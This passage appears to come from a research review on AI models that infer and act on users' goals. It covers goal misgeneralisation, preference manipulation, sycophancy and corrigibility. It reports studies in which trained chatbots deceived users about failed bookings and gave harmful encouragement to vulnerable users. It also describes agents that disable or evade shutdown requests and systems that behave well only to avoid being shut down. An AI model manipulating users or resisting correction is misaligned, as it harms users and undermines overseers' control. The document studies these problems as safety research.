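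With its view turned upside down, the agent instead got stuck and scored about zero. Shah and colleagues call this a failure of capability, and it does less damage than skilful pursuit of the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because a more accurate model of the world helps a system with a biased estimate of the reward pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

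In the fruit game, an assistant could easily learn to collect whatever its partner collects, rather than infer what the partner wants. Both behaviors produce the same moves as long as simulated users never pick up the wrong fruit. If a person picked up a plum by mistake, however, an assistant that had learned to copy would fetch more plums. Testing the assistant with a simulated user programmed to make known mistakes would reveal this difference, and would be the equivalent of the anti-expert test.

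The same failure can happen in a language model that adapts in context. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating simple sums such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had two missing values, which the model had to ask the user for. It then handled sums with one or three missing values correctly, but when no value was missing, it still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question before answering", and the model's behaviour matched the second. Similarly, an assistant that learned to ask clarifying questions from examples containing only unclear requests might also ask unnecessary questions when a request is clear.

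Short training episodes can also hide a wrong goal. In another of their games, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so they learned to favour shields. In a 200-step test, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. An assistant trained only on ten-minute sessions could have similar habits that appear only after an hour.

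Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied it more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. The researchers tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

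The agents chose consistently between two objects, even though training had not taught them how to choose. A single score per object predicted, with about 90% accuracy, which object an agent would usually choose from an untested pair. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour. They also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second goal that did not share those features. These agents were not assistants and did not infer anyone's goal. If assistants behave similarly, one that practises with simulated users and then trains with real people could retain some of what it learned to pursue in the first stage. The two-object test would also suit assistants, because it forces a choice between goals that training never separated.

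More varied training is the obvious remedy, and Shah and colleagues found that it prevented the problem in the platform game CoinRun. For the sphere-visiting agent, they offered only earlier researchers' suggestion to train it with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones. But it is hard to know what to vary. A scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to book restaurants when its user wanted to see friends, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

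Designers can also train the helper to minimise regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible score, instead of maximising its average score. In the example with 1% plum players, a helper that ignores them has an average regret of only 0.1, but a regret of 10 with each plum player. Minimax expected regret training aims to minimise the largest expected regret, so it would concentrate on the plum players. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its gridworld experiments, training on randomly varied worlds led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods resisted it better, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. The designer's generator must still be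 able to produce a world in which the wrong goal leads to a bad result.

### Memorising the training users

Meta-learning adds its own shortcut, in which the system ignores the new user's evidence. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history. Each patient is one task, and the history is the support set. If the symptoms alone identify each training patient, the system can memorise what works for that patient and never use the history. Its suggestions will then be excellent for the training patients, but for a new patient they will be no better than those of a system trained on everyone's data without meta-learning.

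Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

$$I(\hat{y}; D \mid x, w) = 0,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $D$ is the support set, $x$ is the new input and $w$ is the learned weights. The quantity $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the support set tells us about the prediction once we know the input and the weights. When it is zero, changing the user's history makes no difference. The transformers that Aswadi and colleagues trained on few tasks failed differently, because they still used the evidence to choose among familiar tasks.

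Memorising doesn't work in the fruit game, where the same layout can come with either goal. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive, because no single set of answers is right for all of them. Designers of image-recognition tasks get the same effect by shuffling the labels, so a picture of a dog is in class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next. Shuffling doesn't work for prescriptions, because the right drug depends on the symptoms. Real users' requests also contain clues to their preferences. If the only nurse in the training data likes short answers, a chatbot can learn to give short answers to any question about hospital shifts.

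For these cases, Yin and colleagues penalise the information that the network stores about training tasks. They treat the weights as random, with a learned distribution $q(w)$, and add a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss on the query sets} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,r(w)\big).$$

Here $r(w)$ is a fixed distribution that contains no information about any task, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty covers only the weights that the network doesn't use to process the support set, so it discourages storing facts about each training user without discouraging the use of a user's history. Yin and colleagues report large improvements on new tasks, on which ordinary meta-learning sometimes did little better than chance. A related penalty on the network's internal signals instead of its weights sometimes failed, possibly because the network could pass its answer through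 those signals with little penalty.

A system that has memorised its training users can also answer new questions from them, so a test for memorisation has to use new users. Swapping the new users' histories would show directly whether the system uses those histories, but most chatbot studies omitted this control.

### An optimiser with its own objective

A network trained to adapt might learn to run its own search, comparing possible actions by how well they serve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues named this mesa-optimisation in 2019. Shah and colleagues describe it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation in which the learned model searches using an explicitly represented objective, and add that goal misgeneralisation can also occur without search.

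For an assistant, it matters where such a search would get its objective. The search might use the network's current estimate of what the user wants, so that new evidence about the user would change what it searches for. Or it might have a fixed objective that served as a proxy for helping during training. For example, an assistant in the Minecraft game could aim to place blocks that the user won't break. This leads to the right house when the user is attentive, but when the user is tired or can't keep up, it leads to whatever the user fails to correct.

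Both assistants would study the user closely, because predicting which blocks the user will break also helps an assistant pursue the proxy. Quick adaptation to each new user therefore doesn't prove that an assistant has adopted the user's goal. AssistanceZero avoids some of this uncertainty because its designers wrote the search themselves and made it score moves by the predicted house plan, although that prediction can still be wrong. A network that keeps everything in its memory doesn't separate the search from the prediction in this way, and none of the experiments with assistants described so far looked for a search inside such a network.

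A test could distinguish the two objectives by creating a situation where they lead to different actions, such as one where a simulated user wants a wall removed but never breaks a block. Shah and colleagues also propose training several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This could catch a shortcut that nobody anticipated, as long as at least one model had not learned it. But an assistant that acted only when all the models agreed might ask too often to be useful.

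Behavioural tests would also miss a system that pursued another goal but behaved well to avoid being shut down. Shah and colleagues regard this as the most dangerous case. They suggest examining the model's internal computation as well as its actions, but warn that training a model to pass such examinations could produce one that passes them while still pursuing another goal.

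## Could the assistant change what people want instead of adapting to it?

An assistant that has inferred the right goal can still fail the user by changing that goal into one that is easier to satisfy. This is preference influence, which is a change in what a user wants caused by the assistant's behaviour. The preference drift discussed earlier has other causes.

### When persuasion pays

Suppose that an assistant picks a film each evening for a user who likes documentaries. Good documentaries are scarce, so the assistant's choices are worth 0.6 to the user on average. The assistant could easily find thrillers worth 0.9 to someone who enjoys them, but this user would value them at only 0.1. Two evenings of trailers and glowing reviews would give the user a taste for thrillers, though those evenings would be worth 0 in themselves.

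If the assistant's score is the user's satisfaction at the time, persuasion pays over any period longer than six evenings:

| Evenings | Serve documentaries | Persuade, by the user's taste at the time | Persuade, by the user's original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.2 | 2.8 |

Over ten evenings, the assistant scores 7.2 by persuading the user and 6.0 by serving the taste the user already has. Judged by the user's original taste, persuading scores only 0.8. A survey on the last evening would not reveal this, because by then the user enjoys the films more than ever.

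Slower persuasion takes longer to become worthwhile. If changing the user's taste takes $k$ evenings, persuasion does better than adapting over $H$ evenings when $0.9(H-k) > 0.6H$, or $H > 3k$. Persuasion that takes a month would do better only after three months.

An assistant could learn to change what people want without being rewarded for persuasion. Scoring whole episodes favours giving up some reward early if that leads to a higher total, as with the fruit-game helper's questions.

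The assistance game, as usually defined, rules out changing what the user wants by assuming that the user's reward parameter $\theta$ never changes. The argument that the assistant has no incentive to deceive depends on this assumption. If the assistant's actions can affect $\theta$, and its score uses whatever $\theta$ the user has at the time, the assistant can also score well by changing what the user wants.

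The game-playing assistants described earlier could not learn this, because their simulated users kept the same goal throughout an episode. Training with users whose goals change would help an assistant adapt to real people, but it could also teach the assistant to persuade them if the simulated users respond to what it does. Parekh and Losey's robot, which trained with partners who reacted to it, learned to steer people towards blocks it could easily reach. Designers could make the simulated users' goals change only for reasons unrelated to the assistant, but then the assistant would learn nothing about its own influence, including how to avoid influencing people.

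### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of decision-making to preferences that change. Here $\theta$ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge outcomes, including beliefs and emotions. It changes along with the state of the world, with probabilities

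$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so the assistant's action $a_t$ can affect both. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and two of these may score the same event differently. If no policy is best according to every $\theta$ the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous": the designer has to decide whose judgement counts, and the model does not settle the question.

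Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them now, even if he would come to like them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction, judged by what he wants at the time of each exposure, will expose him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead.

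Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The middle column applies each one to the film example over ten evenings:

| What the objective scores | Result in the film example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: each step by the user's preferences at that moment | Persuades | Rewards change towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final: every step by the user's preferences at the end | Persuades | Ignores the user's earlier objections |
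| Initial: every step by the user's preferences at the start | Serves | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts: each step by the preferences the user would have had without the assistant | Serves | Gives up on helping the user develop better preferences |
| Constrained: real-time scores, but no change to how preferences develop | Serves | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic: only the present step | Serves | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits the assistant's abilities |
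| Privileged: every step by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD: no preference the user could have may judge the result worse than inaction | Depends on how the user would do alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several objectives give the right answer about films but have weaknesses that show up in other examples. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on a personalised reward model. If Charlie approved of unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers fitted the model, the chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the model later might not help, because the chatbot may already have strengthened his views. The same could happen with the personalised reward models described earlier if a company fits one to a user's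 choices and then optimises a chatbot for it over long conversations.

An objective based on initial preferences can even move the user away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that scores everything by his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. The objectives based on natural shifts and on privileged preferences can fail in the same way.

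Looking only one step ahead prevents Bob's problem under real-time scoring, but not under final scoring, because Bob judges his conversion after it has changed him. Looking one step ahead also fails with clickbait, because a misleading headline earns a click immediately, while the reader loses trust later than the assistant looks.

ParetoUD avoids harm by requiring a policy to be at least as good as having no assistant under every preference the person might have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved under one preference without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. But the rule can also be too permissive, because it compares a policy with having no assistant, not with the best help available. If the film-lover would have watched nothing without the assistant, which is worth 0, persuasion passes because it is worth 0.8 even under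 the original taste. Persuasion fails if the user would have found documentaries worth 3.0 in total without help.

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks follow the real-time objective, since each click expresses the user's preferences at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final objective, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. These comparisons depend on simplifications. The invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

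### An incentive that an outer loop exposes

Designers could try to prevent persuasion by training a system to optimize only for immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this still works when meta-learning is added. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve a learner's score but the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist.

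In one test, a learner chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per step, compared with −0.5 for constant defection. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a learner should consider only the current reward, and it passes the test by defecting. Cooperation here is like persuasion because it sacrifices reward now to change later conditions.

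Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same, but with large populations many learners cooperated. The same thing happened in a prediction task where predicting one number badly made another easier to predict at the next step.

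An outer loop can favour learners whose earlier sacrifices have paid off, partly because it can compare results over several steps. But population-based training favoured cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation tends to coincide with higher rewards. A simple learner without meta-learning could also mistakenly credit its current cooperation for those rewards, and it kept cooperating in three out of five runs. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

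The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose only task was to predict what users would click. Seeing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user, and this happened earlier with the outer loop. Because the researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, the results show that meta-learning can increase a system's influence, but not that real readers would react this way.

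The outer loop in these experiments tuned learners for a single environment and did not train them to adapt to many users. An assistant trained like the fruit-game helper would have a more obvious incentive to change what users want, because its outer loop is designed to score whole episodes. If its simulated users' preferences could change in response to its behaviour, training would directly reward persuasion that raised the score.

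Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner. In the simple tests, this "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although small populations with frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation. It would also prevent an assistant from building up evidence about any user, because the assistant would move to a different one at every step.

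### Meta-learning to steer people

*MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) openly aims to influence behaviour. It uses meta-learning to train a "principal" to lead unfamiliar learners to the action the principal favours. The main example is a government that uses taxes and subsidies to move consumers from polluting goods to clean ones, without knowing in advance how people will respond. The paper also suggests tutoring systems and health apps, where users might welcome the influence.

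In the experiments, a simulated learner chooses repeatedly among ten options and gradually learns which gives the highest reward. The principal sees the learner's choices but not its underlying rewards or its way of learning. At each step, the principal can raise the reward for the option it favours and lower the rewards for the others, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The principal trains on 15 learners with MAML and also learns to predict a learner's next choice.

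The principal's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the learner chose the favoured option, minus the cost of intervening. For one kind of learner, the average scores on new individuals were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 119 |
| Prediction without meta-learning | 123 |
| Meta-learning without prediction | 133 |
| Both, with no practice on the new learner | 148 |
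| Both, after one practice episode with the new learner | 154 |

Meta-learning and prediction worked better together than separately, and the principal needed hardly any practice with a new learner. It influenced new learners less reliably when they used a different method from the learners in training. In one such test, it scored 103 with learners that seldom experimented and 8 with learners that experimented much more, which was no better than leaving them alone.

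The principal changes the reward each option gives, as a tax does, but leaves the learner's underlying rewards as they were, so it influences the learner's behaviour and not its preferences. Even so, the principal used the same abilities as a helpful assistant when it recognised what kind of learner it had met and predicted how that learner would respond. Whether these abilities serve the learner depends on the objective they are used for, and in this experiment the principal pursued its own.

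### Training on users' approval

An assistant can also learn to influence people when its designers meant it only to please them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings similar to a thumbs up or thumbs down. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and simulated the users with language models. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions.

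The researchers first gave all the simulated users a weakness that a chatbot could exploit. For example, users seeking support approved of encouragement for plans that would harm them, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to give it. The chatbot also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error. When undecided users asked for advice, it left out the risks and greatly increased the share who chose the harmful option. This last result comes closest to changing what users wanted. In the other conversations, the chatbot mostly endorsed what users already wanted or misled them about the facts.

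Real users would not all reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the support conversations with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving appropriately with the rest. Training did not neglect this small group, although the earlier example with 1% of plum players suggested it might. The chatbot could get the highest score only by telling the two groups apart, so training rewarded it for personalising its replies in this way.

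Standard tests could miss this behaviour. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when this data made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

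These users were simulated, and the researchers chose their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings in the advice conversations were unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. The study is therefore evidence that a chatbot can learn to single out vulnerable users, but it provides little evidence about slow persuasion over weeks.

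### Does knowing the user make a chatbot more agreeable?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, leaves their views unchanged. It resembles the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, because a chatbot that agrees with every view it has inferred from a user gives that user no reason to reconsider. Several recent studies have measured how sycophancy changes when a chatbot has a memory or profile of the user.

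Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement, each from a particular simulated user. They counted only inappropriate agreement, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

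Another user's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to information about the individual. The length of the input was not the cause, since a long conversation about mathematics, science and programming lowered the rate by 1.5 points. A conversation of the same length that revealed a user's character raised it by about 2 points, even when it came from a different user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined whether the habit comes from people's choices between responses. People chose the more agreeable response slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 points depending on the dataset. This preference was often strongest when the user deserved agreement, so these choices do not simply teach models to flatter.

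Automated judges may be more of a problem. The researchers took 20 qualities they expected to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a judging model reward a small chatbot for showing or avoiding each one. Chatbots rewarded for showing these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for avoiding them. Meta-learning for chatbots often relies on judging models because it needs so many examples, and this result suggests that the wording of the judging models' instructions matters.

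Results from real conversations are similar but less consistent. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and tested how five models answered their requests for personal advice. When given a memory profile built from a person's chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 45% more overly agreeable answers, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 33% more and GPT 4.1 Mini gave 16% more. Neither the profile nor the full chats significantly changed how agreeable GPT 5.1's answers were. In political explanations, chat context made the two models tested reflect a person's views more only when they could infer those views correctly. Better inference of users' views could therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse.

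The form of the memory also affects how sycophantic an assistant is. *Recalling Too Well*, a 2026 study of chatbots with memory, found that models gave sycophantic answers to 3.9% of science questions and 31.2% of moral questions when they received memories extracted from earlier chats. When they received the chats themselves instead, the rates were 2.4% and 21.4%. The researchers suspected that extraction loses information, but summaries of any length also produced less sycophancy than extracted memories, so shortening alone doesn't explain the difference.

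Removing memory does not eliminate sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that five models were substantially less sycophantic without memory but still failed about 30% of the time. The judging model had access to the user's memories even when the chatbot did not, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement as sycophancy.

These studies measure what chatbots write, not whether people change as a result. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of each person's survey answers, and a third's had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect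 how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers also found that seeking advice from a chatbot can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people.

If the trial had only compared users before and after five days with a personalised chatbot, personalisation would have seemed to cause changes that happened in all the groups. The trial is the best evidence here about real people, but it covered one topic for less than a week. Its chatbots were also not trained to maximise satisfaction over time, so it did not test the incentive in the film example.

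### What would prevent it, and at what cost?

A short horizon removes the incentive to persuade when persuasion is slow. In the film example, an assistant that looks no more than six evenings ahead gains nothing by persuading. But a short horizon also removes abilities that depend on looking ahead. The fruit-game helper that was 80% sure of the goal needed at least three moves left for a question to be worthwhile, so an assistant that looked only two moves ahead would never ask one at that point. If persuasion in the film example took one evening instead of two, it would raise the score over any period longer than three evenings. In these invented cases, a horizon of exactly three steps would permit the question and rule out the persuasion, but such a gap shouldn't be expected in practice. A longer horizon can even reduce harmful influence, as with clickbait, because the score then includes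 its later bad effects.

A penalty on induced change directly discourages the assistant from influencing what the user wants. In the film example, persuasion earns 1.2 more than serving over ten evenings, so a one-time penalty larger than 1.2 would make it worse than serving. Over thirty evenings the advantage is 7.2, and a penalty only slightly above 1.2 would be too small. A penalty of 0.3 for every evening on which the user's taste differs from what it would otherwise have been works for any number of evenings. It reduces what the assistant earns per evening after persuasion from 0.9 to 0.6, the same as serving, so the assistant never makes up for the two evenings lost to persuasion.

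Penalizing the assistant for changing a user's taste requires estimating what that taste would otherwise have been, since nobody can observe the same person with and without the assistant. If the designer uses the user's original taste instead, the penalty also applies to changes the assistant did not cause, and the assistant can then gain by preventing them. Krueger and colleagues want systems with no incentive to change people's preferences, but also no incentive to preserve them, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. A penalty on all influence would discourage the assistant from offering those arguments.

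Scoring by earlier preferences needs no such estimate. It gives the persuader 0.8 and the documentary service 6.0, so persuasion never scores better. But it fails users whose preferences change for reasons of their own. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. An assistant that scores by her earlier preferences will refuse, whether she has given in to temptation or sensibly reconsidered.

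An assistant might use reflective preferences, meaning what a person would want after thinking carefully with the relevant facts, to tell whether the person has given in to temptation or reconsidered. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a case of privileged preferences, because a designer has to decide which reflections count. The assistant would also have to infer preferences that the person may never hold. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, since the assistant cannot tell from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes that reflection would correct.

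All of these remedies also restrict influence that people welcome. Suppose the assistant is a music teacher whose pupil currently values a lesson of simple tunes at 0.6 and a lesson of complex pieces at 0.1. Two dull lessons on music theory would raise the second value to 0.9. The numbers are the same as in the film example, but many people would want the teacher to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can reverse our judgement without changing the mathematics. A formula that uses only these numbers therefore cannot permit the lessons and forbid the trailers.

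Whether the person wanted to change could distinguish the two cases. Someone who signs up for lessons has asked to develop a new taste, but the film-lover has not. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model, which cannot represent such wishes directly because its reward functions score actions and outcomes, not changes from one preference to another. An assistant would then have to infer which changes a user would welcome, as well as what the user wants now, and people can seldom foresee all the ways a long course of advice might change them. The timing of the user's permission would also matter because, once converted, Bob would gladly agree to see more conspiracy theories.

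## How far should an assistant act on goals it has inferred?

An assistant that has inferred a goal can act on it, do nothing, or propose an action and let the user decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a user wants a meeting cancelled. Cancelling is worth +1 to the user if they want it and −2 if they don't. On average, acting is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the user decide is worth 0.6, because the user knows what they want and will approve the cancellation only if they want it.

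### Why an uncertain assistant defers

This is a version of the off-switch game, with which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can disable its switch and act, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. It aims to maximise the person's utility $U$ (the action's value to that person) but doesn't know what $U$ is. If the person always decides correctly, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

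$$\Delta = \min\{P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\}.$$

The first term is how much better waiting is than stopping, and the second is how much better waiting is than acting. Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

The result depends on the person's choice being informative. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

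The original game has no cost for consulting the person. In the meeting example, the gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Probability that cancelling is right | Act | Let the user decide | Gain over the better of acting and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.975 | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

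If interrupting the user carries a penalty of 0.05 and a wrong cancellation carries a penalty of 2, the assistant should stop asking once it is more than 97.5% sure the cancellation is right. With higher stakes, it should be surer before acting alone. If the penalty for a wrong cancellation were 50, deferring to the user would still gain 0.5 at 99% confidence.

People also make wrong decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. In the meeting example, an assistant that is 99% sure does better by acting without asking if it expects the user to decide wrongly more than about 2% of the time, even when asking takes no time or effort. An assistant that is 60% sure should defer to a user who is wrong up to 43% of the time.

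Designers can't solve this by making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and this loss of value was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### The confident learner

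In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only evidence about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, use them to learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself. An assistant that could resolve its uncertainty about the meeting by reading the user's messages would also score 0.6, without letting the user decide.

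Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system stops deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. A capable system can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now, finish learning, and then pursue whatever goal its learning rule has produced.

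Russell replies that the system would become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior had ruled out the right one. Until it was certain, it would act cautiously and ask permission. He adds that a system whose learned goal was very slightly wrong could still give people 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they would achieve alone. The two disagree mainly about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* finds the objection unconvincing, but agrees that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is something left to learn.

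Simple learners can already end up with such a model. In the earlier example, the player wanted limes, but limes were not on the assistant's list, so it ended up a million to one in favour of lemons. With the payoffs from the meeting example, that assistant would expect to gain only 0.000002 by deferring. Russell is right that a prior that included limes would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to think of including them.

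In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game in which a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In one case in ten, a sign error in its code makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the game could otherwise earn.

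A shutdown command doesn't help if the system treats it as advice. The faulty system calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and 0 for shutting down, and nothing it could learn about the person would make shutting down score higher. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any system that ignores the recommendation, which yields an average value of 0.9. Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem as a wrong reward function.

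Even a system hard-coded to obey a shutdown command can avoid situations where someone could give it. If shutting down earns a large reward, a system that is working properly will also shut itself down and produce nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works only until it finds some small benefit in avoiding the shutdown button. Carey wants a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. Carey also wants the system to have no incentive to remove that module.

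### Keeping the assistant correctable

One reply to the confident-learner objection is that people change, so an assistant should never finish learning about them. In the fruit game, a 10% chance of a change of goal before each move kept the assistant's confidence below about 96%. At 96% confidence, deferring gains about 0.07 with the payoffs of the meeting example, enough to justify a consultation that reduces the payoff by 0.05. With a 1% chance of change, confidence can rise to 99.7%, where deferring gains only 0.006. Expecting change also protects only against switches between goals the assistant knows about.

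The other reply is to make acceptance of correction independent of the inferred goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designer penalises refusing a request, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer rewards accepting one, the agent returns to the tile to trigger more requests.

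Hudson's solution starts by letting the agent refuse requests at no cost, which removes any reason to pay for a detour. It then scores each action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1].$$

Here $a_0$ is the action combined with refusal, $a_1$ is the same action combined with acceptance, and $Q$ is the value under the original goal. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 9. Under the original goal, the direct route with refusal is best. Under the new score, the direct route is worth 10 with refusal and $10 + \delta$ with acceptance, so the agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request. Being shut down later does not lower the agent's score, because it receives the score when it chooses the action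 and it looks no further ahead.

Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, without reducing performance before a request arrives. An assistant trained this way would accept a correction even if it thought the correction was a million times more likely to be wrong than right. But the proof requires that blocking requests leave the assistant at least slightly worse off, so it doesn't cover Carey's case of a system that benefits from avoiding the button. The transformation also doesn't make the assistant ask before acting. Hudson acknowledges that the original goal must still give the assistant a reason to keep people well enough informed to know when to intervene. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly separates deference to people from the reward for the task.

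### Correcting a trained network

A designer can read a hand-written list of goals and notice that one is missing, but can't check a meta-trained assistant's prior this way because it is stored in the weights, along with what the assistant learned about how people object. Aswadi and colleagues recovered a transformer's prior over a coin's bias by having it generate flips, but that bias is a single number, and nobody has a comparable method for everything a user might want.

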